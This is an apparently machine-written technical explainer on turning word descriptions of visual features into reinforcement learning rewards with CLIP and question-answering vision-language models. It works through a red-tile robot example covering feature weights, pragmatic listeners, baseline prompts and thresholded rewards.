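# Specifying Reward for Reinforcement Learning Agents by Describing Visual Features in Words

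## Agents, rewards and models that compare images with text

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Someone has to supply the rule for calculating the reward, which can be the hardest part of training a robot that works from camera images. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried using models trained on images and text for this. A person names something visible in ordinary words, and the model calculates a reward from the words and the camera image.

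Suppose a robot has to cross a five-by-five grid of floor tiles, from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. It can move up, down, left or right, one tile at a time. Two of the three tiles between those corners are red, which means the floor there is wet. The straight route takes 4 steps, and the detour through the row above takes 6. Someone says "stay off the red floor".

```
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
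.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
S  R  R  .  G      S = start, R = red tile, G = goal
```

### How reward selects a route

The *state* is the whole situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, what colour each tile is and where the water is. The *observation* is what the robot's sensors pick up, here a camera image. The two can differ because the image shows red paint but may not show the water. The *actions* are the four moves, and the *policy* is the agent's learned rule for choosing among them based on what it observes. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) describes its robot tasks in these terms and assumes, for simplicity, that each state produces exactly one image.

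A *reward function* gives the agent a number for each state or step, and training looks for the policy with the highest *total reward*, the sum over a whole run. (Many systems shrink later rewards by a discount factor. The sums below leave it out.) For a robot escaping a maze, Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives −1 for every step before it gets out, which makes the quickest escape the best one. The same rule works on the tiles, with an extra amount for each red tile the robot moves onto:

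| Route | Steps | Red tiles | Total, red tile adds 0 | Total, red tile adds −1 | Total, red tile adds −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4 | 2 | −4 | −6 | −10 |
| Way round | 6 | 0 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

With no extra penalty for red tiles, the robot goes straight through the water. At −1 per red tile, the two routes earn the same total reward, and a larger penalty makes the robot take the detour. So a reward function can penalise red floor and identify every tile's colour correctly, yet still produce a robot that drives over red floor, if the penalty is smaller than the reward lost by taking the detour.

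The agent has to discover all this from the reward numbers alone. If red adds nothing, the first move up and the first move right both earn −1, and the two extra steps that make the detour worse come later in the run. Reinforcement learning methods therefore mostly work by estimating what Sutton and Barto's opening chapter, *Introduction*, calls value, which is the reward an agent can expect to collect from a state onward, as opposed to the reward it earns immediately.

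### Features, and why a colour is awkward to reward

"The tile underfoot is red" is a *feature*, a property of a state that can be present or absent, or that one can measure. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, use mushrooms as their example. Each mushroom gets a list of zeros and ones (green or not, striped or not), each feature has a weight, and the reward is the weighted sum:

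$$R = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots + w_K\phi_K$$

Here $\phi_k$ is 1 if the mushroom has feature $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the *feature weight*. The last column of the table above has the same form. One feature is "a step has passed", with weight −1, and the other is "the tile underfoot is red", with weight −3.

In a simulator, $\phi$ is easy to compute because the program that draws the tiles already holds a list of their colours and can look up the one under the robot. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a physical robot has no such list and must compute the reward from its own sensor readings.

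Even a reward rule based on colour is hard to write by hand. A colour camera records each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue. Suppose a programmer wants to penalise a robot for standing on a red tile, and does so whenever the red number is above 150. A red tile in shadow may fall below 150, and a grey tile in bright light may rise above it. Human vision mostly corrects for the colour of the light, but a camera without a similar correction records the same tile as different colours at noon and at dusk. Comparing red with green and blue helps with brightness, but a red bucket on a grey tile would still trigger the penalty. The programmer also has to specify which pixels show the floor and which part of the floor is under the robot, and that part may be out of view if the camera points forward.

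By this point the programmer is building a small vision system to train another one. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem across robotics. The usual alternative is extra hardware, and the paper lists thermal cameras for tracking liquids and accelerometers for telling whether a door is open. Its method replaces the hand-written rule with a classifier trained to tell success from failure. A user supplies example images of success, then answers 25 to 75 yes-or-no queries while the robot practises. The robot learned to drape cloth and shelve books within one to four hours. Each new task still needs its own images and answers, which take much more effort to provide than a sentence.

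### How CLIP compares an image with a sentence

A *vision-language model* is a model trained on images and text that can score how well the two match or answer questions about an image. Much of the work on rewards from language began with CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. They used 500,000 search queries and took at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each, so that common subjects would not make up too much of the data.

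CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and the text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. In versions of CLIP that use a vision transformer, the image encoder cuts the picture into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes information between the vectors over many layers before condensing them into one.

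Radford and colleagues first tried to train a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow because many different captions could suit the same photograph. They switched to an easier task, in which the model gets a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ captions and must match each caption to its image. Training pushes the embeddings of the $N$ true pairs together and those of the other $N^2 - N$ pairings apart. Their batch size of 32,768 gives over a billion wrong pairings per batch.

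"Together" and "apart" refer to *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by their lengths, so the score depends only on direction. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. The sentence "a robot on a red floor" has the embedding (3, 4), a photograph of the robot on a red tile has (4, 3), and one of the robot on a grey tile has (5, 0). All three have length 5. The red photograph scores (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96 and the grey one (3×5 + 4×0) / 25 = 0.60. Doubling the red photograph's embedding to (8, 6) leaves its score at 48 / 50 = 0.96.

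CLIP's cosine scores for real images and captions fill only a small part of the possible range from −1 to 1. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel and colleagues (2021) use the cosine to grade image captions. They never saw a negative value on the four collections they checked, and they multiply the cosine by 2.5 to spread the scores over roughly zero to one. Most raw scores are therefore between 0 and about 0.4.

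Small gaps within that band carry a lot of information, because of how the training works. CLIP divides each cosine by a learned number, the temperature $\tau$, before converting the scores into probabilities. For image $i$ the probability of its own caption is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\cos(v_i, u_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(v_i, u_j)/\tau)}$$

where $v_i$ is the image's embedding and $u_j$ that of caption $j$. Training raises $p_i$, and does the same in the other direction, from captions to images. Suppose there are just two captions, and the right one scores 0.28 against 0.22 for the wrong one. At the starting temperature of 0.07 the right caption gets a probability of 70%. At 0.01, the lowest that Radford and colleagues allowed, it gets over 99%. CLIP learns to rank captions against each other, and nothing in its training fixes what a score of 0.28 means by itself. An agent that receives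 the raw cosine as its reward gets the 0.06 difference and none of the sharpening.

### Models that answer questions

The other common kind of vision-language model produces text. One widely copied open design is LLaVA, which Vo (2026) describes in *From Pixels to Prompts*. An image encoder taken from CLIP turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, and a small network converts these into the format a language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and the question as one sequence and computes a probability for every possible next word.

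Those probabilities can serve as a score. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) inserts the sentence into a fixed question, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no", and uses the probability of "Yes" to measure how well the image and sentence match. *DEPICT* (2026), a method for checking whether generated images fit their prompts, still uses this question for part of its score.

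Both kinds of model yield one number for an image and a sentence, but they combine the two at different stages. CLIP computes the image embedding independently of the sentence, so the same list of numbers must serve for every possible sentence. A question-answering model can relate particular words to particular parts of the image, which matters when meaning depends on word order. Lin and colleagues note that CLIP's text encoder can behave like a "bag of words", confusing "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". The same problem arises on the tiles with "a robot beside a red tile" and "a red robot beside a tile".

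Winoground is a benchmark of paired images and captions that require this kind of care to match. The CLIP model that Lin and colleagues tested matched every image and caption in an item correctly 7.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing and 85.5% for people. On Winoground and a similar benchmark, the yes-probability scored two to five times as high as earlier CLIP-type methods.

Scoring images with a question-answering model takes more computation than scoring them with CLIP. With CLIP, a program encodes the sentence once and then runs the image encoder once per picture. A question-answering model has to run its language model, often with billions of parameters, on every picture it scores, and Singh and colleagues put a typical training run at tens or hundreds of thousands of states. One way to reduce the computation is to query the large model for a limited number of judgements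 and train a small reward model on them. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this method, in which a vision-language model is used to compare images by how close they come to a goal described in words.

The two kinds of model have become less distinct since 2021. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) lists several recent embedding models that developers made by retraining question-answering models to output embeddings. The two kinds still differ in their output, which is a vector to compare for embedding models and a probability of "Yes" for question-answering models.

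Newer models are also better at visual tasks, though surfaces remain difficult. In *AppCon-Bench*, Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026) showed people and 12 openly available question-answering models a reference object and two candidates, and asked which candidate was made of the same material after a change of lighting or shape. People scored 80.2%, the best model 77.0%, and an older LLaVA model 49.9%, where guessing gives 50%. The best model was slightly ahead of people when the lighting changed (79.9% against 77.3%) but well behind when the shape changed (74.1% against 83.1%). Because the materials differed in gloss and metallic look, we can learn little from the test about red paint, but more about the water, which a camera would mostly pick up as shine.

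### Three questions about a described reward

Suppose one of these models scores the robot's camera images for red floor, and the robot trains on those scores. Whether the robot then stays out of the water depends on the answers to three questions.

Even occasional errors in detecting a visual feature can matter, because training reinforces whatever scores well and so can lead the agent to encounter those errors more often than it would by chance. Singh and colleagues describe policies that learn to reach states that a classifier wrongly labels as successful. Similarly, if a red tile in deep shadow is classified as grey, a robot in training could learn to prefer the shadowed tile.

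The feature a person describes may not match what they want. Someone who says "stay off the red floor" presumably wants the agent to avoid water. If somebody mops a grey tile, that tile is wet, but a penalty on red doesn't cover it. The penalty is a *proxy reward*, a reward that stands in for the goal and can differ from it.

The agent may learn a different visual feature from the one described in the reward. If a robot is rewarded for avoiding red tiles, and those tiles are always in the bottom row during training, a policy that steers by the wall beside that row and always takes the row above earns the same reward as one that looks for red. The wall is then a *visual shortcut*, and a robot that relies on it will drive over the red tiles if they are one row higher.

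## What a description of a feature says about reward

Someone who says "red is bad" makes a claim about one feature weight. In the linear model $R = w \cdot \phi$, a route earns the sum of its features over every step, each multiplied by its weight. On the tiles this leaves only two things to count, the steps and the red tiles:

$$R(\text{route}) = w_{\text{step}} \times \text{steps} + w_{\text{red}} \times \text{red tiles}$$

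"Red is bad" means that $w_{\text{red}}$ is negative. It doesn't specify how negative, and the robot's route depends on that. If the step weight stays at −1 and the red weight is −2, the straight route earns −4 − 4 = −8 and the detour earns −6, so the robot takes the detour. With a red weight of −0.5, which also fits "red is bad", the straight route earns −4 − 1 = −5, so the robot drives over both red tiles.

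The robot's choice switches at a red weight of −1 because the detour adds two steps and avoids two red tiles. In general, the robot takes the detour when the penalty per red tile is larger than the number of extra steps divided by the number of red tiles avoided. A weight that works on one floor can therefore fail on another. If shelves stood on the two tiles above each red one, the detour would take 10 steps, and even a robot with a red weight of −2 would drive across the red tiles, because crossing would score −8 and the detour −10.

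Including a number in the sentence helps only if the speaker and the robot share a scale. Doubling every weight doesn't change the robot's route, so the robot can't work out from "red is −2" how strongly to avoid red unless it also knows that each step is −1.

People rarely supply these ratios when they talk freely. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) paired online workers for 813 flight-booking games. One player had secret weights for eight flight features, such as price and airline, and described the flight they wanted in their own words, and the other player booked a flight. Some messages were as short as "anything but american", while others tried to cover every preference. Even the thorough ones left the trade-offs between features ambiguous. For example, if a traveller says only that they dislike JetBlue and stopovers, the assistant can't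 tell whether to book a direct JetBlue flight or a Delta flight with one stop.

### Descriptions and instructions

The speaker could have avoided the problem of magnitude by saying "go up first". That is an instruction, which picks out an action, whereas a description rates a feature. "Stay off the red floor" has the grammar of a command but mostly works as a description, because it applies wherever red turns up. (It could also mean an absolute ban, which is a different kind of rule from a weight.)

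In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues worked out when instructions are more useful and when descriptions are. Their nine mushrooms combine three colours with three textures. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth +1, solid 0 and striped −1, so a spotted green mushroom is worth 3. The listener visits patches of three different mushrooms and picks one from each. Before the first patch, a speaker who knows the values sends one message. An instruction names one of the nine mushrooms. A description pairs a feature with a number, such as "blue, −2", which is more exact than "blue is bad".

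A *literal listener* takes the message at face value. If it is told to take the spotted green mushroom, it does so when that mushroom is present and otherwise picks at random. If it is told "green, +2", it discards every set of weights in which green is not +2, averages over the rest, and picks mushrooms with a probability that rises steeply with their expected reward. The weights of the unmentioned features average to zero, so in a patch with one green mushroom, the listener picks it 99.5% of the time.

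The speaker's best message depends on the *horizon* $H$, the number of patches the listener will visit. The speaker can see only the first patch, so the value of a message is a weighted average:

$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\text{future}}$$

Here $U_{\text{present}}$ is the reward the listener can expect in the visible patch, and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the average of that reward over all possible patches. At $H = 1$ only the visible patch counts, and at $H = 4$ the unseen ones make up three quarters of the total.

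Instructions lose their value as the horizon grows because any particular mushroom appears in only a third of patches. The instruction "Take the spotted green one" earns 3 in those patches and about −0.4 in the others, where the listener guesses, so it averages 0.75. The description "Green, +2" helps in the 76% of patches that have a green mushroom, and earns about 1.3 on average across all patches. A listener who knew all the weights would average 1.75.

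Sumers and colleagues simulated near-optimal speakers in all 84 possible starting patches, with horizons from 1 to 10, nine instructions and 30 descriptions (six features with five values each). With one patch to visit, instructions reached the maximum of 1.75. Descriptions came close, but only because three mushrooms are few enough for one feature to single out the best. With five mushrooms per patch, instructions led by more. At longer horizons, descriptions overtook instructions. In one example, the speaker first steered the listener to a spotted red mushroom in view, then warned about blue, and finally described green, which was irrelevant to the visible patch but mattered most elsewhere.

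The same reasoning applies to the robot. "Go up first" is the better sentence for someone standing beside the robot at the start corner, but it is nearly useless for someone about to leave the robot alone in a building full of differently tiled rooms.

People behave roughly as the simulation predicts. The researchers recruited 119 participants and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each advised 28 tourists, for 2,772 messages in total. Each tourist would visit one, two or four patches, but the participant could see only the first. Participants preferred instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for the others. A literal listener acting on their messages would earn 0.79 per future patch, compared with 0 for picking at random.

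The experiment is good evidence that people know when a description is worth giving, but it may apply less well to "red is bad." Participants built their messages from drop-down menus, including one for the number, so the experiment does not test whether a listener can recover the magnitude from ordinary speech.

### From chat messages to weights

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied feedback in ordinary language in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*. They had 104 pairs of people play ten levels of a game with coloured shapes. In each level, one player, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points, without seeing their values. The other, the teacher, could see the values and afterwards typed whatever they liked into a chat box. Colour determined whether an object gained or lost points, and shape determined how many. The colours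 and shapes had different meanings for different teachers, so the learner had to work them out from the chat.

The researchers' method splits each message into a *sentiment*, which is a single positive or negative number, and the *target features* that the sentiment is about. Some of the players' own messages show how it works:

| Message | What the sentiment applies to | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
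| "I think Yellow is bad" | Yellow | −16 |
| "The light-blue squares are high valued" | Blue squares | +13 |
| "Top left would have been better" | The objects in that corner | +17 |
| "Not a good move" | Whatever the robot just collected | −10 |

The first two are descriptions. The third recommends a different action and the fourth judges past behaviour. For those two, the program therefore has to look up which objects were in the corner or which ones the robot took. Descriptions appeared in 34% of rounds and judgements of behaviour in 63%. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved.

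The program then estimates the weights by *Bayesian linear regression*. It starts from a guess of 0 for every weight, with a wide spread (a variance of 25), and treats each sentiment as a slightly noisy measurement (a variance of 0.5) of the weights it refers to. If yellow is a single feature, the first message moves its weight to

$$\frac{25}{25 + 0.5} \times (-16) \approx -15.7$$

So after the first sentence, the program's estimate almost equals that sentence's score. If a second message about yellow scored −8, the estimate would move to −11.9, close to the average of the two scores.

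This turns "yellow is bad" into a magnitude, but the −16 has little to do with how bad yellow is. It comes from VADER, an off-the-shelf program that rates the tone of a text from −1 to 1. The researchers multiplied its output by 30, the factor that worked best of the several they tried. No object in the game is worth −16, and a teacher who used stronger words would produce a larger penalty for the same objects. This is good enough for a game that mostly requires telling good objects from bad ones. On the tiles, the robot's route changes at exactly −1, so the choice of multiplier could decide whether the robot drives through the water.

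The researchers built three artificial learners. The "literal" one works as described above. The "pragmatic" one adds two rules of thumb about conversation. It treats a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise, with a sentiment of +15, and after every message it lowers the weights of all the features the teacher did not mention. The third is a small neural network, trained on the recorded games to predict the teacher's weights directly from the words and the robot's last run.

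They then paired 148 new people with these learners. Scores are percentages of the best possible score. The last column comes from a separate test on recorded messages, in which the learners received only descriptions:

| Learner | Live games | Descriptions only |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 | 40.6 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 58.2 |
| Neural network | 35.0 | 53.2 |
| Human | 44.3 | – |

The pragmatic learner nearly matched human learners, even though the humans had the advantage of seeing their score. The neural network did well on descriptions overall but failed on negative ones, such as "Red is bad", which were rare in its training data. A modern language model would be unlikely to make the same mistake, since this network represented a message as an average of its words and learned from 388 rounds of play. Still, anyone building such a system should test it on criticism and praise separately,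 because an average over both can hide a failure on one.

### Reasoning about why the speaker chose a sentence

The two rules in the pragmatic learner are shortcuts for a more general idea. People choose what to say, so the choice itself carries information. Someone who reports eating "some of the cookies" probably didn't eat all of them, or they would have said so. A *pragmatic listener* applies this to reward. It has a model of how speakers with different weights would talk, and uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the sentence $u$ to the weights $w$:

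$$P(w \mid u) \propto P(u \mid w)\,P(w)$$

In the tile example, a robot can recover some of the missing magnitude by considering why the speaker chose to speak. Suppose the robot ignores colour until someone says "red is bad", and then considers red weights of −0.5 and −2 equally likely. The average is −1.25, so a literal robot takes the detour, which earns −6. If the speaker had stayed silent, the robot would have taken the direct route, which earns −8 if the true weight is −2 and −5 if it is −0.5. If speakers choose between talking and silence with probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$, a speaker whose weight is −2 talks 88% of the time, and one whose weight is −0.5 talks 27% of the time. A pragmatic robot that accounts for this should raise the probability of −2 from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 77%, after hearing the sentence.

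All of this assumes the speaker thought about this particular floor. If the speaker was making a general remark about red, people with either weight would be equally likely to make it, and the right probability is still 50%. The robot would be overconfident because its model of the speaker was wrong.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, simulated this type of error with the mushrooms. (Inverse reward design applies similar reasoning to reward functions written by a programmer.) Their speaker cared only about the visible patch, but the listener assumed a longer horizon, inferred too much from the message, and did worse than a literal listener. Their remedy is for the listener to treat the horizon as unknown and infer it together with the weights. The listener can then take an instruction as a sign that the speaker is focused on the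 visible patch, and a description as a sign that the speaker is thinking further ahead.

*How to talk so AI will learn* tested this remedy on messages from real people. The listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.94 per future patch, and the literal listener earned 0.79. Listeners that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 with a horizon of one patch and 0.91 with four. A listener that was told the true horizon earned 0.93, slightly less than the one that inferred it, because people did not follow the theory exactly.

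Pragmatic reasoning raised the reward from instructions by 0.42 but lowered the reward from descriptions by 0.07, probably because the model assumes speakers will say whatever makes the listener act best, whether or not it is true. In a patch with one spotted mushroom, a literal listener picks it 91% of the time when told "spotted, +1" and 99.5% of the time when told "spotted, +2", so a speaker who wants that mushroom picked should exaggerate. Real participants almost always gave the true number, but the pragmatic listener still allowed for exaggeration and treated +2 as a serious possibility when they said +1.

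Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give a more general reason for caution. They compare robots that assume a person is deliberately teaching with literal robots, which assume the person is simply pursuing their own goals. They prove that a robot that wrongly assumes a person is teaching does no better than a literal robot that fails to notice it is being taught. The literal robot is by definition the best response to a person who isn't teaching, so with that person it does at least as well as a robot that assumes teaching. If the person then starts to teach the literal robot, its results can only stay the same or improve.

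They also checked this against recordings of 60 people moving through grids with orange, purple and cyan tiles, where each colour was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2). The robot had to infer which colours were dangerous from the path a person took. Even when people were trying to teach, the robot that assumed they were teaching did no better than the literal one. One reason is that people vary. The teaching model gave the better fit for only 70% of the participants told to teach. In simulations, this variation explained only part of the gap. The participants gave demonstrations rather than sentences, but the coloured tiles make the task closely resemble the red-floor problem.

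In the coloured-shapes game, by contrast, the pragmatic learner gained most on descriptions. The results are compatible because the two pragmatic learners made different assumptions about speakers. The one in the shapes game treated "pink circles" as praise, which matched how teachers there wrote, while the one in the mushroom task expected exaggeration, which did not match how people described mushrooms. Lowering every unmentioned weight is also riskier for criticism than for praise, since a person who complains only about red floor may be content with the rest of the building.

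In the flight game, the benefit was small. Lin and colleagues measured how often the inferred weights picked the right flight from three new ones. They did so 57.8% of the time when inferred from the words alone, 52.8% when inferred only from which flight the person was asking for, and 59.1% when inferred from both. The combined result is about as good as knowing three of the eight weights perfectly and nothing about the rest.

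### What the weights leave out

Several recent systems do not rely on words to set the size of a feature's weight. FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), uses a person's corrections to decide which features belong in the reward and fits the weights to demonstrations. It ignores the "even further" in "Stay even further away from the laptop". Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, also start from a task described in words, but set the weights by asking people which of two outcomes they prefer.

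In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) do try to get a magnitude from language. A language model reads the sentence and proposes a change to each relevant weight, along with its confidence. When the car is near a traffic cone and a puddle, "Stay away!" leads to a small change, and "Stay away from cones" leads to a larger one for cones. The system combines these proposals with a physical correction, such as a turn of the steering wheel. In simulated driving, the language model's proposals did about as well alone as they did combined with the correction. With 15 non-expert drivers, they did significantly worse alone, partly because people said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any one feature. The method also assumes that the proposed changes are right on average, which the researchers did not test directly.

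A description can also leave features out. "Red is bad" gives no guidance about the glass door at the end of the corridor. An omission is some evidence that a feature's weight is small, since Lin and colleagues found that people tend to mention their most extreme preferences, but people also forget things. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot works out which features a person's demonstrations covered poorly, treats their weights as unknown, and shows the person pairs of motions that differ in those features. In simulation, this beat standard preference learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

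FLEX instead uses a language model to guess what the person left out. It can add a missing feature, widen "laptop" to all electronics, or drop a feature that doesn't matter. In a grid test that required widening a feature, FLEX scored 0.91 and a method that could only add features scored 0.59, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible route to 1 for the best. Guessing in this way works for preferences that most people share but fails for personal or unusual ones. Masked IRL, a related method, uses language to pick out the parts of the state that matter when learning from demonstrations.

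A weighted sum also cannot express some rewards that depend on *combinations of features*. Suppose in the shapes game a pink square is worth 9, a pink triangle 2, a yellow square −9 and a yellow triangle −2. With one weight per colour and one per shape, a pink square and a yellow triangle must together be worth the same as a pink triangle and a yellow square, because both pairs contain the same colours and shapes. But the first pair is worth 7 and the second −7. The usual fix is to give each combination its own feature, such as "pink square". The number of features then grows quickly, and "yellow is bad" becomes a claim about several weights. The floor example has the same problem if red tiles are harmless when dry.

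Finally, these experiments mostly assume that words are already *grounded*. The mushroom listeners share a dictionary with the speaker. In the shapes game, the researchers wrote lists of synonyms, so that "magenta" and "violet" both counted as pink, and the game already stored the colour of every object. A robot with a camera has to compute the feature from the image, for instance by scoring the image against a sentence, and the score may fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An error in this score has the same effect as an error in the weight. If the red weight is −2 but the model gives each red tile a score of only 0.4, the effective penalty is 0.8 per tile. The straight route then earns −5.6 against −6 for the detour, so the robot drives through the water.

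## Scoring camera images against a sentence

A program can score how well a camera image matches a sentence such as "a robot on a red floor", then use that score as a feature or directly as the reward. A reward computed by comparing the embeddings of the image and the sentence is a *similarity reward*.

### From camera frame to policy update

Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP in this way in 2023 to train simulated robots. Training goes as follows:

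1. The text encoder turns the sentence into an embedding. This happens only once.
2. The policy chooses an action, and the simulator works out the next state.
3. The simulator renders that state as an image. (A real robot would take a photograph.)
4. The image encoder turns the image into an embedding.
5. The program compares the two embeddings, and the result is the reward for that step.
6. The program stores the old state, the action, the reward and the new state in a memory called a replay buffer.
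7. The learning algorithm draws stored steps from the buffer and uses them to adjust the policy.

Steps 2 to 7 then repeat. To save time, the program scores training steps in batches, 3,200 at a time for a humanoid robot that trained for 10 million steps.

The policy gets only a single number from the vision-language model, and in these experiments it doesn't get the image either. Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* that in this line of work the policy acts on the simulator's record of the state, and only the reward model uses the image. The experiments can therefore show whether CLIP scores a scene well, but not which visual cue a policy trained on camera images would learn.

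### Raw cosine similarity

The simplest similarity reward is the cosine itself:

$$R(s) = \cos(v_s, u)$$

Here $v_s$ is the embedding of the image of state $s$, and $u$ is the embedding of the sentence. The drawback is CLIP's narrow band of scores, which *ReCAST* (2026) attributes to the way image and text embeddings occupy separate cones. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) took 22,000 pairs of captions, one real and one altered, for the same image. The median score was 0.303 for the real captions and 0.294 for the altered ones. (The captions were long, and in 43% of pairs the altered words came after the point where CLIP cuts off the text, so shorter sentences would probably show a larger gap.)

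On the tiles, this narrow band can defeat a penalty entirely. Suppose an image of the robot scores 0.28 for "a robot on a red floor" when the tile is red and 0.24 when it is grey. Each step costs 1, and the red weight is −2, which is enough to make the robot take the detour if the feature is exactly 0 or 1. With raw cosines the totals are:

| Route | Sum of scores | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight (2 red tiles, 2 grey) | 1.04 | −4 − 2.08 = −6.08 |
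| Detour (6 grey tiles) | 1.44 | −6 − 2.88 = −8.88 |

The robot drives through the water. A heavier penalty makes this worse, because the six grey tiles on the detour add up to a higher "red" score than the two red and two grey tiles on the route through the water. Subtracting 0.24 from every score makes a heavier penalty favor the detour, but it leaves a score of only 0.04 per red tile, so the robot takes the detour only if the red weight is below −25.

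A constant offset does no harm when every run has the same length, since it adds the same amount to every policy's total. Rocamonde and colleagues ensured equal lengths in CartPole, a test problem in which a cart has to balance a pole, by removing the standard rule that ends a run when the pole falls. With that rule, any positive reward per step would teach the agent to balance the pole, even if CLIP's scores were meaningless.

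Rescaling the scores doesn't necessarily help. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) averages the cosine over a group of sentences, then adds 1 and divides by 2 to get a result between 0 and 1. This would turn 0.28 and 0.24 into 0.64 and 0.62, which halves the gap. The method also scores each image against a group of negative sentences, and gives the reward more influence when the difference between the image's scores for the two groups is far from its usual value.

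Chen and colleagues (2026) still used the raw cosine, but as a baseline to compare their own method against. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that scores from a model not trained for the task often need normalising, thresholding or differencing before they can serve as rewards.

### Baseline prompts

An image's embedding also reflects its lighting, background and style, which all affect the cosine. Rocamonde and colleagues reduce their influence with a *baseline prompt*, a second sentence that describes the ordinary scene. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline prompt is "a humanoid robot". The difference between the two sentences' embeddings should then mostly represent kneeling.

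Let $g$, $b$ and $s$ be the embeddings of the goal sentence, the baseline prompt and the image, each scaled to length 1. Draw a straight line through $b$ and $g$, and let $\text{proj}(s)$ be the point on that line closest to $s$. The reward is

$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\alpha\,\text{proj}(s) + (1-\alpha)\,s - g\right\|^2$$

where $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0$ the projection drops out. Since $s$ and $g$ have length 1, $\|s-g\|^2 = 2 - 2\,s\cdot g$, and so

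$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 2\,s\cdot g) = s\cdot g$$

which is the raw cosine.

For other values of $\alpha$, it helps to split the gap between $s$ and $g$ into a distance $a$ along the line and a distance $d$ at right angles to it. The formula then becomes

$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a^2 + (1-\alpha)^2 d^2\right)$$

Raising $\alpha$ shrinks the penalty for everything off the line. At $\alpha = 1$, only the image's position along the line counts, which depends on how much better the image matches the goal sentence than it matches the baseline prompt.

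This example uses made-up but realistic scores. The goal sentence is "a robot on a red floor", the baseline prompt is "a robot on a floor", and the cosine between them is 0.9. One photograph shows the robot on a red tile in a dim corridor, and the other shows it on a grey tile in good light.

| Photograph | Match with goal | Match with baseline | R at α = 0 | R at α = 0.5 | R at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
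| Red tile, dim | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.280 | 0.813 | 0.991 |
| Grey tile, bright | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.300 | 0.788 | 0.951 |

The raw cosine ranks the grey tile higher because the bright photograph matches any sentence about a robot better. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the order is right, but the offset is larger, so the program would still have to subtract a constant when routes differ in length.

Rocamonde and colleagues found that most values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gave a better reward than either extreme, probably because the line between two sentences doesn't capture everything relevant. Baseline prompts brought CLIP's scores for a kneeling humanoid closer to human labels, especially with smaller CLIP models, but there is less evidence that they improve what the robot learns. On three poses that the humanoid had failed to master with the raw cosine, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 made little difference and larger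 values made the results worse.

### Rival sentences and a threshold

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, instead make the goal sentence compete with others. The probability of goal sentence $l$ takes the same form as in CLIP's training:

$$p_l = \frac{\exp(v_s\cdot u_l/\tau)}{\sum_{l'}\exp(v_s\cdot u_{l'}/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over the goal and its rivals, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The reward is 1 if $p_l$ exceeds a threshold $\beta$, and 0 otherwise.

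Suppose an image scores 0.28 for "red floor" and 0.24 for "grey floor". Dividing the difference by a temperature of 0.01 gives 4, so the probability of red is

$$\frac{e^{4}}{e^{4}+1} = \frac{54.6}{55.6} \approx 0.98$$

If an image of a grey tile has the two scores reversed, its probability of red is about 2%. With a threshold of 0.9, red tiles count as 1 and grey tiles as 0, and a red weight of −2 is enough to make the robot take the detour.

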